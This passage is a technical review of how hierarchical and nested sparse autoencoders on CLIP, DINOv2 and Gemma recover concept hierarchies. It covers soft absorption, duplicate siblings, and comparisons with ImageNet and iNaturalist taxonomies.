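MP-SAE produced no links on CLIP. On Gemma, two of the three runs produced a single parent with its children, and the third produced nothing. Yet MP-SAE had the best reconstruction on every encoder, leaving only 6% of the variance on CLIP unexplained. When Grandien and colleagues linked its latents with the other similarity measure, they got a graph, but the supposed parents were active only 12% of the time their children were, and the children were almost never more specific than their parents.

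Costa and colleagues had found that MP-SAE's latents overlap a lot across the whole dictionary, but that those active on the same image overlap little. They took this as a sign of hierarchy. The empty graph weakens that interpretation. If MP-SAE had separate latents for "bird" and for what "chicken" adds to it, both should fire on chickens. The empty graph is easier to explain if the loop first selects a latent that matches most of the image, leaving little for a more general one to add.

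H-SAE failed in a different way. Its gates guarantee that a child feature fires only when its parent does, but the images that activated a child were barely more alike than random images. One parent responded to kitchens and living rooms, another to the environment and pollution, and their children had no clear connection to either theme.

Nearly all of H-SAE's children scored as less specific than their parents, but this doesn't mean that they represented broader concepts. A child that fires on an arbitrary selection of its parent's images will usually look more general, because those images are less alike than the ones that activate the parent most strongly. A second measurement also suggests that the selection was arbitrary. When the researchers averaged the vectors of each latent's 20 strongest images, the averages for different H-SAE latents had a mean cosine of 0.85, compared with 0.58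 to 0.65 for the other designs. Averages over unrelated images tend to resemble one another because the differences cancel out.

The small top level may partly explain this poor result. This H-SAE had only 361 parents, 32 of which were active on every image, so an average parent fired on 9% of images. In Muchane and colleagues' main experiments on Gemma 2 2B, the top level had up to 16,384 latents, and at that width an average parent fires on 0.2% of inputs. A latent that fires on 9% of images can hardly represent a single concept, and this also affects the 16 children under it. The result is strong evidence against this configuration but weaker evidence against gates in general.

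### Soft absorption

A parent can fire every time its child does and still be unreliable. Suppose a chicken latent has taken over part of the "bird" direction, so that it adds half a unit of "bird" for each unit of its own activation. Suppose also that three photographs of chickens each contain 4 units of "bird". The bird latent then supplies whatever is missing:

| Photograph | Chicken latent | "Bird" added by the chicken latent | Bird latent | Total "bird" |
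|---|---|---|---|---|
| a distant chicken | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| a chicken in a yard | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| a close-up | 6 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The reconstruction is correct for all three photographs, and the implication score is 1. But the bird latent is at least as strong as the chicken latent in only one of them, so dominance is 0.33, and the correlation between the two latents is −1. If the chicken latent's activation reached 8, the bird latent's activation would fall to zero, and the soft absorption would become ordinary, hard absorption.

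Soft absorption matters to anyone who relies on how strongly a latent fires. If a sparrow image had the same 4 units of "bird" but sparrows had no latent of their own, the bird latent would fire at 4. Sorting a collection by this latent would put the sparrow first and the close-up of a chicken last, although both are equally birds.

Grandien and colleagues found signs of soft absorption in every design that produced a usable graph. The TopK SAE scored low on both dominance and correlation. The two Matryoshka SAEs did better overall, particularly the one with nested sparsity. H-SAE rules out hard absorption between a parent and its own children, but the strengths of parents and children were still poorly correlated. The average correlation was above zero in all the designs, but in a substantial number of families it was negative, meaning that the parent weakened as its children grew stronger.

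These scores use only activations, and factors other than absorption can lower them. A correct parent can be weaker than its child, for example when a photograph shows an egg but no chicken. Also, if all the encoder's vectors have about the same length, a larger "chicken" component leaves less room for "bird", so even a perfect SAE would show a negative correlation. Establishing absorption would require checking that the chicken latent's decoder direction contains some of the bird direction.

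Wittenmayer and colleagues named each latent in a nested-dictionary SAE by finding the word whose CLIP vector was closest to the latent's decoder direction. This worked well for the general latents in the smallest dictionary but failed for the finer ones, so they added the parents' decoder directions to those before finding the closest word. This is indirect evidence that the finer latents hold only refinements, such as what "sailboat" adds to "boat", because a latent that had fully absorbed its parent would already point towards the whole concept. The finding applies to only one SAE and doesn't rule out partial absorption.

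### Siblings that fire together

To check for duplicates, Grandien and colleagues calculated the Jaccard index between each latent in the nested-sparsity SAE and its closest sibling. On CLIP, the index was above 0.5 for about 1,700 latents, roughly half of those in the graph. On DINOv2, it was above 0.5 for about 700, or a third.

An index of 0.5 is a lot of overlap, since two latents that each fire on 150 images must share 100 of them to reach it. If they stood for two breeds of dog, two thirds of the photographs that activated one would also have to show the other, which is very unlikely in an ordinary collection. Some of these siblings could be compatible concepts, such as "husky" and "puppy", or things that often appear in the same picture, such as roosters and hens. The rest must be near-duplicates or latents that fire on images that don't show their concept. Without labels, there is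 no way to tell how many siblings belong to each group.

On CLIP, the average overlap index between a latent and its closest sibling was 0.07 at level 1 and between 0.46 and 0.49 at levels 2 to 4, where latents also stopped becoming more specific. This casts doubt on the depth of the graph, because near-copies of a latent can create extra levels. If one chicken latent fires on 1,000 images and a second fires on 900 of those images and no others, the second counts as a child of the first. A third that fires on 800 of those 900 adds another level, although all three stand for "chicken".

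Siblings overlapped far less in the other designs, with an average Jaccard index of 0.02 for both the TopK SAE and the nested-dictionary SAE, compared with 0.32 for nested sparsity. Their siblings may exclude each other better, but rare latents seldom fire together anyway, so a low index is weak evidence of this. The comparison suggests a tradeoff, since the SAE that did most to keep parents active alongside their children also had the most siblings firing together. Looser sparsity would explain both.

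*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) reported almost no duplication in a nested-dictionary SAE with 12,288 latents. When latents were compared by the 16 images that activated each most strongly, only 20 of 75 million pairs had a Jaccard index above 0.5. But most of those pairs were unrelated, and the comparison could miss duplicates, because two chicken latents that activate on nearly the same 1,000 images could easily have different top 16s.

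### Comparisons with labelled taxonomies

Grandien and colleagues checked their measure of specificity against ImageNet using labels in place of latents. The check supports the measure, but it doesn't test whether an SAE's latents match the ImageNet hierarchy.

The measure is also less reliable when scores differ only slightly. Pach and colleagues, who developed the underlying coherence score, showed people the images that most strongly activated each of two latents and asked which set was more focused on one thing. People agreed with the score in 79% of cases overall and in 94% when the two scores were at least 0.8 apart. When the scores were less than 0.1 apart, they agreed in only 56%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Grandien and colleagues count a child as more specific however small the difference, so their results are quite noisy for parents and children with similar scores.

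#### ImageNet categories in DINOv2

In *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) compared latents with the ImageNet hierarchy. They trained an L1 SAE with 12,288 latents on each of DINOv2's 40 layers. For every latent, they listed the ImageNet classes on which it fired and found the smallest WordNet category that contained them all. Coverage is the share of that category's classes on which the latent fires. One latent at layer 24 fired on 7 of ImageNet's 59 bird species, a coverage of 0.12.

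General latents became more common in the later layers. At layer 24, most latents fired either on a single class or on many unrelated ones. Ninety latents at layer 36 fired on several classes and had a coverage of exactly 1, so each matched a whole category and nothing outside it. These categories included whales, warships, woodwind instruments, and sharks and rays. A later study, *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025), also looked for latents that match WordNet categories and reported that SAEs capture complex semantic structure in image encoders.

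Full coverage is good evidence that these 90 latents have no missing subtypes, because a whale latent that missed killer whales could not reach it. Grandien and colleagues' graphs lack this kind of labelled evidence. But the 90 latents are less than 1% of the SAE, and some of the categories are tiny. ImageNet has only two classes of whale, the killer whale and the grey whale. A large category has many more chances for an exception, and one exception would barely lower coverage. A dog latent that missed one breed out of a hundred would still score 0.99.

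Olson and colleagues also examined individual latents. In absorption, a child latent fires in place of its parent, so a whale latent is evidence against absorption only if the SAE also has a latent for killer whales and both fire on the same photograph. A stricter test would be to find latents for a category and for its classes, then measure the general latent's recall separately for each class.

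#### The tree of species

Pach and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE on CLIP's vectors for images from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs with species labels. They gave it nested dictionaries of 3, 16, 69, 359 and 1,536 latents to match the first five levels of the species tree, from kingdoms to families. If the SAE followed the tree, the first few latents would stand for kingdoms such as plants and animals, and the last ones for families.

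One test placed each latent in the taxonomic tree by taking the 16 images that activated it most strongly, finding the lowest common ancestor of each pair, and averaging the depths of those ancestors. An average depth of 2 means that the images come from the same phylum but different classes.

| Part of the dictionary | Intended level | Average depth if it matched | Average depth found |
|---|---|---|---|
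| first | kingdom | 1 | 3.33 |
| second | phylum | 2 | 2.92 |
| third | class | 3 | 3.85 |
| fourth | order | 4 | 3.86 |
| fifth | family | 5 | 4.06 |

Pach and colleagues conclude that the SAE's hierarchy can line up with the human one. The trend is in the right direction, but it is weak. The depth increased by only 0.7 from the first part to the last, where a perfect match would give 4, and the second part was more general than the first. (The first part has only three latents, so its average could easily be off.)

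The method probably makes general latents look too specific. An "animal" latent whose 16 strongest activations were all on photographs of ducks would count as a duck latent, even if it also fired on every other animal. A random sample of all the images that activate the latent would be fairer. The comparison also doesn't test activation implication, because it doesn't check whether a bird latent fires on the same photographs as a duck latent.

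#### Writing the taxonomy into the dictionary

Fixing the dictionary in advance avoids the problem of finding the right parents. *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) builds one from WordNet. Its entries are a vector for a top category, such as "animal", and the differences between each category and its parent, such as "mammal minus animal" and "cat minus mammal". A photograph of a cat is then represented by the sum of the entries along the path from "animal" to "cat". According to the paper, if the dictionary instead contained a vector for each whole concept, the sparsest description of a cat would be "cat" alone, with "animal" and "mammal" completely absorbed into it.

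Below the top level, a dictionary built from a taxonomy contains only differences, such as "cat minus mammal", so representing a cat requires the more general entries to be active too. An SAE has no such rule and can learn the whole "cat" vector whenever that lets it use one fewer latent. But somebody has to supply the taxonomy, and a dictionary built from WordNet could not have revealed that CLIP groups billiards with swimming pools.
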